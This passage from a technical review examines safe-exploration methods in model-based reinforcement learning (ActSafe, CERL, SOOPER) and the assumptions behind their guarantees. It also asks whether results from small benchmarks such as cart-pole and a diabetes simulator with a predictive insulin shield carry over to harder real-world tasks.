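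ActSafe followed later in 2024, from a team that included the same three researchers. CERL mainly improves its policy within the set of policies it classifies as safe, while ActSafe is also designed to enlarge this set. In its first phase, ActSafe ignores the task reward and chooses safe policies that lead to states where its models are uncertain. The new data reduce this uncertainty, so it can classify more policies as safe. In its second phase, it searches the enlarged set for the policy that earns the most reward.

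As and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ActSafe stays within its budget in every episode with high probability. They also give a number of episodes that is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. If *T* is the number of steps per episode and *D* the number of state variables, the requirement contains the factor:

T⁶·(1 + √D)⁴·D

Doubling the episode length multiplies this factor by 64, and going from 4 state variables to 100 multiplies it by about 4,500. These are worst-case figures, and ActSafe needed far fewer episodes in experiments, but they show why a guarantee that is useful on a small system may be useless on a large one.

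The small tests used a pendulum and a cart-pole, with Gaussian processes as models, and each agent explored for ten episodes. The pendulum broke its safety limit whenever it turned faster than 6 radians per second. On cart-pole, the limit was half a metre from the centre, and the size of a violation depended on how far the cart moved beyond it. ActSafe stayed within both limits while learning. A version without pessimism, which used the same kind of model but trusted its average prediction, was unsafe. But ActSafe's pessimism left it with a final policy that earned less reward than those of the less cautious agents.

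This comparison is good evidence that uncertainty estimates can make exploration safer. But the tests were short, and the systems had few enough variables for Gaussian processes to work well.

For the camera-based Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe used an ensemble of recurrent neural networks and collected data for 200,000 steps before safety counted. This warm-up was only 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, but it lasted 200 full episodes. The ActSafe paper says it is impractical to keep an agent safe with a randomly initialised neural network and no other prior knowledge. It suggests that developers could collect the warm-up data in a controlled, supervised setting.

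After the warm-up, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than the agents it was compared with, though LAMBDA earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks, where the robot received little reward until it reached its goal, ActSafe violated the constraint only once.

Its success again depended on more than the world model. When As and colleagues replaced the log-barrier optimiser with the one from LAMBDA, the agent exceeded its budget despite having the same warm-up data. The practical version also lacks the theoretical guarantee, because nothing ensures that the real environment lies within the range of the ensemble's predictions.

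### How SOOPER keeps within its safety budget

Wendl and colleagues presented SOOPER at a workshop in 2025 and published the full paper in 2026. SOOPER combines a safety theorem with an algorithm that can also control simulated humanoids and learn from images. It starts with a cautious backup policy, which developers can train in a simulator or on recorded data.

SOOPER does not commit to a single model. After each episode, it considers every model *f* that satisfies:

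|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β·σ(s, a)

Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the epistemic uncertainty and β sets the width of the range. In the theory, a model must also have satisfied this condition after every earlier episode, so the set of plausible models can only shrink. Before the first episode, the set represents the developers' prior knowledge, such as a simulator and a limit on its error.

The backup policy takes over when the cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and there is no discounting. If the estimate for an action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the backup policy takes over. In the safety proof, the backup policy then stays in control until the end of the episode.

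The proof starts with the backup policy, which meets the budget under every plausible model and so is safe to use immediately. Whenever the learner's action passes the check, the agent can take it, switch to the backup policy and still meet the budget on average. If the next action fails the check, the agent makes that switch. If the backup policy never has to take over, the checks keep the expected cost within the budget.

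SOOPER's backup policy may continue to incur some cost as long as the expected total stays low enough, so SOOPER can handle systems that have no completely safe state, unlike methods that rely on returning to one. But it has to estimate the cost of the whole remaining future.

Discounting can still give too little weight to later harm. At γ = 0.95, an accident with a cost of 1 counts for less than 0.1 if it happens 45 steps later. With a budget of 0.1, the theorem would permit an action certain to cause this accident if there were no other costs. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this problem but makes the agent rely on predictions further ahead.

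SOOPER also trains its agent inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the backup policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid handovers when it can earn more by acting safely itself. An extra reward for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate phase that ignores the task, which ActSafe has. On cart-pole and a simulated race car, the backup policy took over less often as training progressed.

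### What the theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy as the number of episodes grows. Both results depend on strong assumptions.

The initial backup policy has to meet the budget under every model the developers consider plausible, and one of those models must be correct. The true dynamics must also stay within the predicted range as the agent learns. To ensure this, the theory requires a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics, but Fiedler and colleagues found that engineers have no reliable way to derive that limit.

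The theorem also assumes that random noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one step to the next. It requires a known limit on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change with the state and action. The limit on cost does not hold in Safety Gym, where the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone.

The agent must also be able to start again after each episode, which is easy in a simulator but harder in a chemical plant that runs continuously. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems to future work, learning without resets and guaranteeing that the agent will avoid particular dangerous states.

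The penalty for uncertainty has to be large enough to cover the worst plausible model. The theorem gives this formula for its weight λ:

λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √D)·β/σ_noise

*C* is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant that limits the model's uncertainty, *D* is the number of state variables and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's random noise. The table gives the product of the two factors that depend on the horizon and the number of state variables. In their standard versions, the simulated walker and humanoid in SOOPER's experiments have 24 and 67 observed variables:

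| State variables | 1 + √D | Product at γ = 0.95 | Product at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 57 | 297 |
| 24 (walker) | 5.9 | 112 | 584 |
| 67 (humanoid) | 9.2 | 175 | 909 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 209 | 1,089 |

The horizon affects the penalty more than the number of variables does. Going from 4 to 100 variables makes λ less than four times as large, while raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it more than five times as large. With a longer horizon, the agent also adds the penalty over more steps, so the total penalty grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon if the uncertainty is the same at every step.

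An example with four state variables shows how strict this is. If γ = 0.99, C = 1, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, then λ = 5,940. With a budget of 10 and a backup policy whose predicted cost is zero, the uncertainty ‖σ‖ must average less than about 0.000017 per step, or the penalty alone will use up the budget. An agent that could learn only by repeating one action in one state and averaging the noisy results would need about 140 million measurements to become that certain. A Gaussian process can also learn from similar states and actions, but the requirement is still extremely demanding.

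The formula also gives a larger penalty when the environment is less noisy, because the proof compares probability distributions, and those of two slightly different predictions overlap less when there is less noise. As σ_noise approaches zero, λ grows without limit, even though a nearly noise-free system may be easy to predict.

In practice, researchers treat λ as an adjustable setting. For ActSafe, As and colleagues state this explicitly. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on cart-pole and found that higher ones met the safety constraint more reliably but reduced performance. They do not report the value used in their main experiments, so readers cannot tell how far it was below the theoretical one. Testing values of λ on the real system may cause the violations it is meant to prevent.

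The practical version of SOOPER departs from the theory in other ways. It estimates uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble, which does not guarantee calibration. Like MBPO, it trains on rollouts from the learned model. It estimates later costs with a learned value function, so errors in that function can also affect the safety check. The theorem therefore supports the algorithm's design, but its safety guarantee does not cover the agents in the experiments.

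### SOOPER's record in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a robot in Safety Gym. They first trained a cautious backup policy in a simulator whose dynamics differed from the test environment's. In four tasks, they varied physical properties such as motor strength, friction or the length of the pole. The mismatch was larger in the fifth task, a simulated race car, because the training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

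SOOPER's experiments were each repeated with five random seeds, and costs were estimated from 128 trajectories at a time. Its largest measured average cost stayed within the budget in all five tasks. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also met the constraints. This is much broader evidence than tests on cart-pole alone, and the larger samples make moderate risks easier to detect than in CERL's experiments.

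The table compares the main tests of ActSafe, CERL and SOOPER:

| Test | Input to the agent | What the agent had in advance | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe on a pendulum and cart-pole | A few state variables | Assumed safe starting policies | No safety costs in ten episodes |
| CERL in Safety Gym | Camera images | No warm-up data reported | Average cost within budget |
| ActSafe in Safety Gym | Camera images | 200,000 steps of warm-up data | Few violations after the warm-up |
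| SOOPER in five simulated tasks | State variables | Backup policy from a different simulator | Average cost within budget |
| SOOPER on a real race car | Motion-capture measurements | Backup policy from a physics-based simulator | Average cost within budget |

The backup policy was important for performance as well as safety. One Safety Gym task used a smaller goal than the original, so the robot had to search more precisely. Agents that started their learning policy from scratch did not master this task within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup. SOOPER succeeded by starting from a policy trained on the larger goal. An agent whose backup simply stopped the robot also met the safety constraint, but it learned more slowly.

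SOOPER met its constraints on all five tasks even when some of its assumptions were violated. The researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, after training the backup policies without it. The noise did not follow a bell curve and affected the dynamics in a more complicated way than the theory allows. SOOPER also stayed safe on a Safety Gym task with three backup policies of differing caution, all of which met the constraint themselves.

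In another experiment, SOOPER controlled cart-pole from three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images. Wendl and colleagues report that it was the only method tested that met the constraint throughout learning. However, they had already trained a vision network and a backup policy in a version of the task with different dynamics, so SOOPER had less to learn about the images during this period. Its model predicted changes in the network's compressed features, which is much easier than predicting whole images.

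Another experiment replaced the simulator with recorded data. The backup policy for a Safety Gym task was trained on 2 million recorded transitions before SOOPER began to explore. SOOPER improved on this policy while keeping its average cost within the budget. But its safety record leaves out any accidents that happened while the recorded data, equivalent to 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, was being collected.

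The strongest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while a controller adjusted its steering and throttle 60 times per second. Delays in the motors and the motion-capture system made the car's movements harder to predict. The backup policy came from a simulator based on known physics, and SOOPER then learned directly on the car.

Across five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup policy's reward while meeting the safety constraint throughout learning. This shows that a learned model can guide safe improvement on fast physical hardware. The car may still have hit things, because the constraint allowed a limited total penalty for collisions. Each penalty depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted much less than a crash. Five runs are too few to rule out a substantial risk that another run would exceed the limit.

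Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a backup policy trained on about 25,000 transitions from the real car. SOOPER again improved its driving while staying within the budget. This version still depended on a simulator, because the researchers had used the simulator-trained policy to collect the data.

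## Do results on small tasks carry over to harder ones?

Most of the good safety records for learned models come from small tasks or simulators. Their value as evidence about a hospital or a chemical plant depends on the conclusion being drawn. A success on cart-pole is fairly good evidence that a mechanism can work. Conclusions about which method is better are often wrong on harder tasks, and there is very little support for using a cart-pole result to predict how often an agent will fail on a different system.

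### Can the mechanism work?

A single success can show that a mechanism works under the conditions tested. For example, Koller and colleagues' two-step safety plans showed on cart-pole that an agent with a way back to safety can explore safely without accurate long-term predictions. Ideas like this have carried over fairly well to harder tasks. ActSafe's pessimism kept safety violations rare on a pendulum and, after a warm-up, on tasks with camera images, although its theoretical guarantee does not extend to the camera tasks.

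Failures on small tasks can be even more informative. In Fiedler and colleagues' tests, SafeOpt with the usual fixed error range of two standard deviations often broke its safety limit on a function with only one input. This result already disproves the claim that two standard deviations are always enough.

A method's failure on a small task shows only that the method doesn't work on every task. It may do badly there because the task lacks a feature that the method exploits, and still be useful on a larger task.

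### Does the better method stay better?

Developers often use small tasks to decide which methods to test at a larger scale. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) checked how well this works for model-free agents. Rainbow, an agent from 2018, combines six improvements to DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. Rainbow's developers tested it on 57 games, which took an estimated 34,200 hours on graphics processors, according to the 2020 paper. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the analysis on cart-pole, three other small control tasks and five miniature Atari games. They added each improvement to DQN on its own, then removed each one from the complete agent.

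Combining all the improvements gave a better agent on the small tasks, as it had on the full Atari games. Distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole range of possible total rewards instead of only the average, had also helped on the Atari games, but its results on the small tasks were less consistent. Adding it to DQN made performance worse on some of them, and removing it from Rainbow made performance better on others. A cautious agent would need this improvement more than most, because it can't tell from an average whether a rare accident is possible.

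Another finding from the small tasks did carry over. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that squared error worked much better on all their small tasks. On 60 full Atari games, squared error with a newer optimiser, Adam, clearly beat the original combination of the Huber loss and an older optimiser. With the older optimiser, the Huber loss tended to be better, so the original choice was reasonable.

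For agents that practise in world models, results can change even between two versions of the same task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared the Hopper robot in OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated tasks that use the same physics engine. In the DeepMind version, the robot has one more joint, the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the episode continues after a fall. On the Gym version, MBPO and another model-based agent, Aligned Latent Models, matched or beat the model-free Soft Actor-Critic. On the DeepMind version, neither model-based agent earned any reward, while Soft Actor-Critic made some progress.

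The different treatment of falls does not explain most of this gap. When the researchers let Gym episodes continue after a fall, MBPO struggled, but ALM did about as well as before. Voelcker and colleagues point out that TD-MPC2, which also plans with a learned model, performs strongly on the DeepMind Hopper, so not all model-based agents fail there.

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks. MBPO consistently outperformed Soft Actor-Critic on Gym. With the same settings, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy on six of the DeepMind tasks, even though Soft Actor-Critic could learn them. ALM showed the same pattern.

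The researchers measured the models' one-step error as a percentage:

100 · ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖

Here *y* contains the true next observation and reward, and ŷ the prediction. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 100 per cent. On all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25 per cent. On the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed, it stayed above 25 per cent, and on the Hopper tasks it exceeded 100 per cent. These errors were measured on the agent's own experience, which was also the model's training data. MBPO's practice rollouts were one step long in these experiments, so compounding error did not cause the failures.

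Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. This allowed MBPO to learn tasks on which it had completely failed. But on four of the six tasks tested, it still did not consistently learn faster than Soft Actor-Critic. They concluded that the performance gap was fundamental and that current techniques could not close it.

Less than a year later, the same researchers found a way to close much of this gap. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traces the failures to two design choices in MBPO. The first is that one network predicts the next state and the reward together, without putting them on a common scale. Suppose the state variables typically vary by 10 and the reward by 0.1. In a squared-error loss, misjudging one state variable by a tenth of its usual variation adds 1,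 while misjudging the reward by all of its usual variation adds only 0.01. The network therefore learns little about the reward. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, it predicted rewards close to zero when the true rewards were much higher.

The second problem is that MBPO predicts the change in the state instead of the next state. This made its predictions much more uncertain here, although the practice is common and works well for many smooth systems. Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic on five of the seven DeepMind tasks where it had failed. Neither change was enough alone. The two Hopper tasks remained unsolved, partly because their contact sensor readings jump when the foot touches the ground.

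The most worrying result for safe exploration is that two methods built on MBPO, which filter, penalize or reject uncertain predictions, both failed on the humanoid task until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the underlying model. Checking uncertainty did not make up for a badly trained model. A network that predicts a safety cost between 0 and 1 alongside much larger state variables could have the same fault. It would then predict costs near zero, making dangerous actions look safe.

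Even sets of tasks as large as established benchmarks can produce contradictory rankings of algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, using 114 datasets and nearly a million hours of processor time. No algorithm dominated, and the leaders differed substantially between environments. Tuning also changed the rankings on 49 datasets, where IQL, a common algorithm, ranked below BCQ, another common one, with published settings but above it after both were tuned.

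These benchmark studies compared methods by reward, not safety violations, but they give little reason to expect the safest method on cart-pole to also be the safest on a humanoid.

### What changes on a harder task?

The table compares the small tasks from RL-AR's experiments with three harder settings:

| | Cart-pole, reactor and simulated glucose | Many-jointed robot | Manipulation from camera images | Real patient |
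|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 3 or 4 observed variables | 45 for the quadruped ANYmal D | 49,152 numbers in a small colour image | Few measurements of a very complex body |
| Hidden state | None in three tasks, 11 of 12 variables in two-hormone glucose | Friction, load, ground ahead | Friction, weight, objects behind the arm | Insulin sensitivity, digestion, stress, illness |
| Stability | Pole falls quickly, and the reactor can heat itself | Can fall, with sudden changes at each footstep | Many objects stay put, but grasps slip and liquids spill | Usually slow, but an overdose acts after a delay |
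| Horizon | Plans of 20 to 100 steps | About 50 steps to foresee a fall one second ahead | Seconds for a grasp, minutes for a whole task | Hours |
| Known equations | Yes, with some wrong parameters | Good for rigid parts, weaker for contact | None that predict the images directly | Approximate, and different for each patient |
| Data coverage | Easy to cover in a simulator | Depends on how varied the recorded policies are | Mostly successful demonstrations | Little data per patient and no free experimentation |
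| Observed failures | As many as researchers want | Plentiful in simulation, costly on hardware | Missed grasps are easy to record, serious accidents are not | Severe events are uncommon, and nobody may provoke them |

Dimension is the most obvious difference between small tasks and harder ones, but probably not the most important. The two versions of Hopper have almost the same number of dimensions, yet MBPO learns one and fails on the other. As with error growth, dimension matters mainly because it affects how much data is needed.

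The most serious difference is probably that harder tasks lack both known equations and data on failures. On small tasks, the agent usually gets its knowledge of what happens beyond the safety limit from known equations, either through the model or through a backup controller that engineers derived from them. Without equations, the agent has to learn this from recorded accidents, and there may be no records of the worst ones.

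The next factor is hidden state, as when two patients with the same glucose reading may need different doses. No amount of data from the first patient is enough to predict how the second will respond. The system's stability and the horizon then determine how much time the agent has to notice its mistake.

### Eight safe policies meet new patients

A diabetes simulator lets researchers change the hidden state while keeping almost everything else the same. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults. The patients could have type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump or type 2 without one. The simulator has 18 internal variables. Every five minutes the agent receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, and recommends an insulin dose and a meal size.

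The researchers tested eight model-free algorithms designed to keep safety cost under a limit. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained a separate policy on a single patient. Each policy trained for 5 million steps, or more than 47 years of simulated treatment. They then tested it for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in its age group.

The main measure is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table gives this share in per cent without a shield, followed by the change in percentage points when a predictive shield was added for unseen patients:

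| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
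| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the researchers' target of keeping training patients in the healthy range 80 per cent of the time, but all seven missed it on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, missed it even on the training patients. On unseen patients, the seven algorithms' scores fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, which means two to three more hours a day outside the healthy range. Most of this extra harm would not have counted as failure under RL-AR's limit of 10 mg/dL.

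Only two pairs of neighbouring algorithms swapped places in the ranking, although most of the differences between algorithms were small compared with the variation between training runs. Results on the training patients were therefore a fair guide to which algorithm would do better on other patients, but a poor guide to how safe it would be.

Training on only one patient probably widened the gap. Kwon and colleagues chose this to imitate a shortage of patient data, and a policy trained on many patients might perform better on a new one. But the simulator used the same family of equations for every patient, so real patients could differ in ways that these virtual patients did not.

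### A shield with a learned glucose model

The shield leaves the policy unchanged and checks its recommendations. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most promising, combines each with every possible meal size and predicts glucose for the next two hours. If the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or exceeds an upper threshold set below 180, the shield makes the action less likely:

new probability ∝ old probability · e^M

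*M* is −5, −10 or −15 for a flagged action, depending on the algorithm, and zero for an action that no rule affects. At −5, a flagged action that the policy would have chosen 95 per cent of the time is still chosen about 11 per cent of the time if no other action is flagged. The shield therefore makes dangerous actions less likely but does not rule them out.

CPO and PPO-Lag had their largest gains, 13.5 and 14.2 points, in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over all eight algorithms, the gain was about 8 points in that group and between 4 and 5 in each of the other two. The shield also helped when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, but it could not correct PCPO's poor performance, because it can only choose among actions the policy proposes.

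Kwon and colleagues compared this shield with fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps, for example stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. The results for CPO in type 1 diabetes show a trade-off:

| Protection | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |

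The predictive shield gave the best overall control, but the fixed rules prevented more lows, which are the more immediate danger. A learned model can therefore improve average results and still protect less well than a simple rule against one particular harm.

The shield also made the tests roughly 30 to 40 times slower. This may be acceptable when the agent acts every five minutes, but it would be a serious obstacle for a robot that acts 50 times per second.

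### How accurate is the glucose model near danger?

The glucose model, called BA-NODE, adapts to each patient. Several neural networks each predict a different pattern of glucose changes, and the model adds these patterns together in proportions that suit the patient. It finds the weights *w* by minimizing:

‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

*G* contains the patterns predicted for earlier periods, *y* contains the changes that occurred, and λ penalizes extreme weights. This calculation is quick and doesn't require retraining the networks.

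On held-out days of simulated data, BA-NODE's average error over the next two hours was 2.8 mg/dL. Its error at the two-hour mark was 3.6 mg/dL, so the error grew slowly. A standard model of the same type had errors of 3.2 and 4.1, and a transformer had errors of 4.1 and 5.4. BA-NODE also had the lowest error at every shorter horizon tested, starting at 30 minutes.

The errors were far larger on a separate test set, even with weights adapted to each patient. The table gives the average error in mg/dL:

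| Age group | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30.0 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Adolescents | 16.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Adults | 12.8 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

Adapting the weights reduced these errors by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with using the same weights for everyone with the same type of diabetes.

The shield flags glucose predictions below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a safety margin of 10 mg/dL above the threshold for low glucose, 70. Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of about twice the model's typical error on the held-out days. They prove that if the model overestimates glucose by more than the margin with a probability of at most α, an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 for the next two hours with a probability of at least 1 − α. But in five of the nine groups in the table, the average error is larger than the margin. Some of these errors may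 not cause lows, because they are underestimates or occur at high glucose levels, but a small α is still hard to justify for these patients. The proof also doesn't cover flagged actions, which the policy may still take.

When the current reading is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield doesn't use predictions. Small amounts of noise in this range made it overreact by repeating unnecessary corrections, such as recommending sugar, so the original policy makes most of the decisions there. Below 60, a fixed rule recommends sugar and discourages insulin, whatever the model predicts.

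Another problem is that the check uses the lowest glucose value from the present onwards. If the reading is already 75, that value is below 80 whatever the action, so the check flags every action and can't identify the best one. The simulated sensor can also drift by up to 10 per cent, so a true value of 72 may appear as anything from 65 to 79 even before random noise is added. In this range, neither the sensor nor the model reliably shows whether the patient is above or below the limit.

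The model is therefore more useful for keeping a patient away from danger than for choosing actions once the patient is near it. The simulator blocks insulin when the reading is below 70, and another rule discourages large doses between 70 and 180. The policy needed a shield because it was unreliable on new patients, yet between 70 and 80 it can still give a small dose without any prediction of the effect. A low average error over all glucose levels would not reveal this weakness.

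### What small tasks are good for

The best argument for small tasks is that researchers can repeat them often. The slowest of Obando-Ceron and Castro's four small control tasks took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, while one Atari game took about five days on a graphics processor. Their results on the small tasks were inconclusive with ten runs per method. The uncertainty shrank when they increased the number to 100, which would be impractical for most large tasks.

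Small tasks need little compute, so safety studies could repeat training many times, but they often stop after five or six runs. SafeCARL makes better use of small tasks, with 100 runs.

Faster experiments also make it easier to find the causes of failures. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced MBPO's failure by changing one design choice at a time and restarting training after each change. Their faster version of the software needed about 4 days of processor time for a set of experiments that would have taken the original more than 100. By late 2024, about a thousand papers had cited MBPO, but only two earlier studies had reported testing it on the DeepMind tasks. The long computing time such tests required may help explain why the problem went unnoticed for years.

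Results on small tasks would also be a better guide to harder ones if developers built in the differences that matter most. They could hide some variables, delay the effects of actions, change the system after training and include a rare fault absent from the training data. The diabetes simulator does several of these things, and tests with it revealed a problem that testing on the training patients alone would have missed.

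These results do not replace tests on the real system. Experiments with SOOPER's race car and Dai and colleagues' walking robot show that learned models can work outside a simulator, but they included too few trials to estimate how often a rare accident would happen. The evidence for patients is weaker still, because the diabetes results come entirely from simulation. Kwon and colleagues caution that events such as unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the shield's predictions and call for validation with real clinical data before anyone uses it in treatment.
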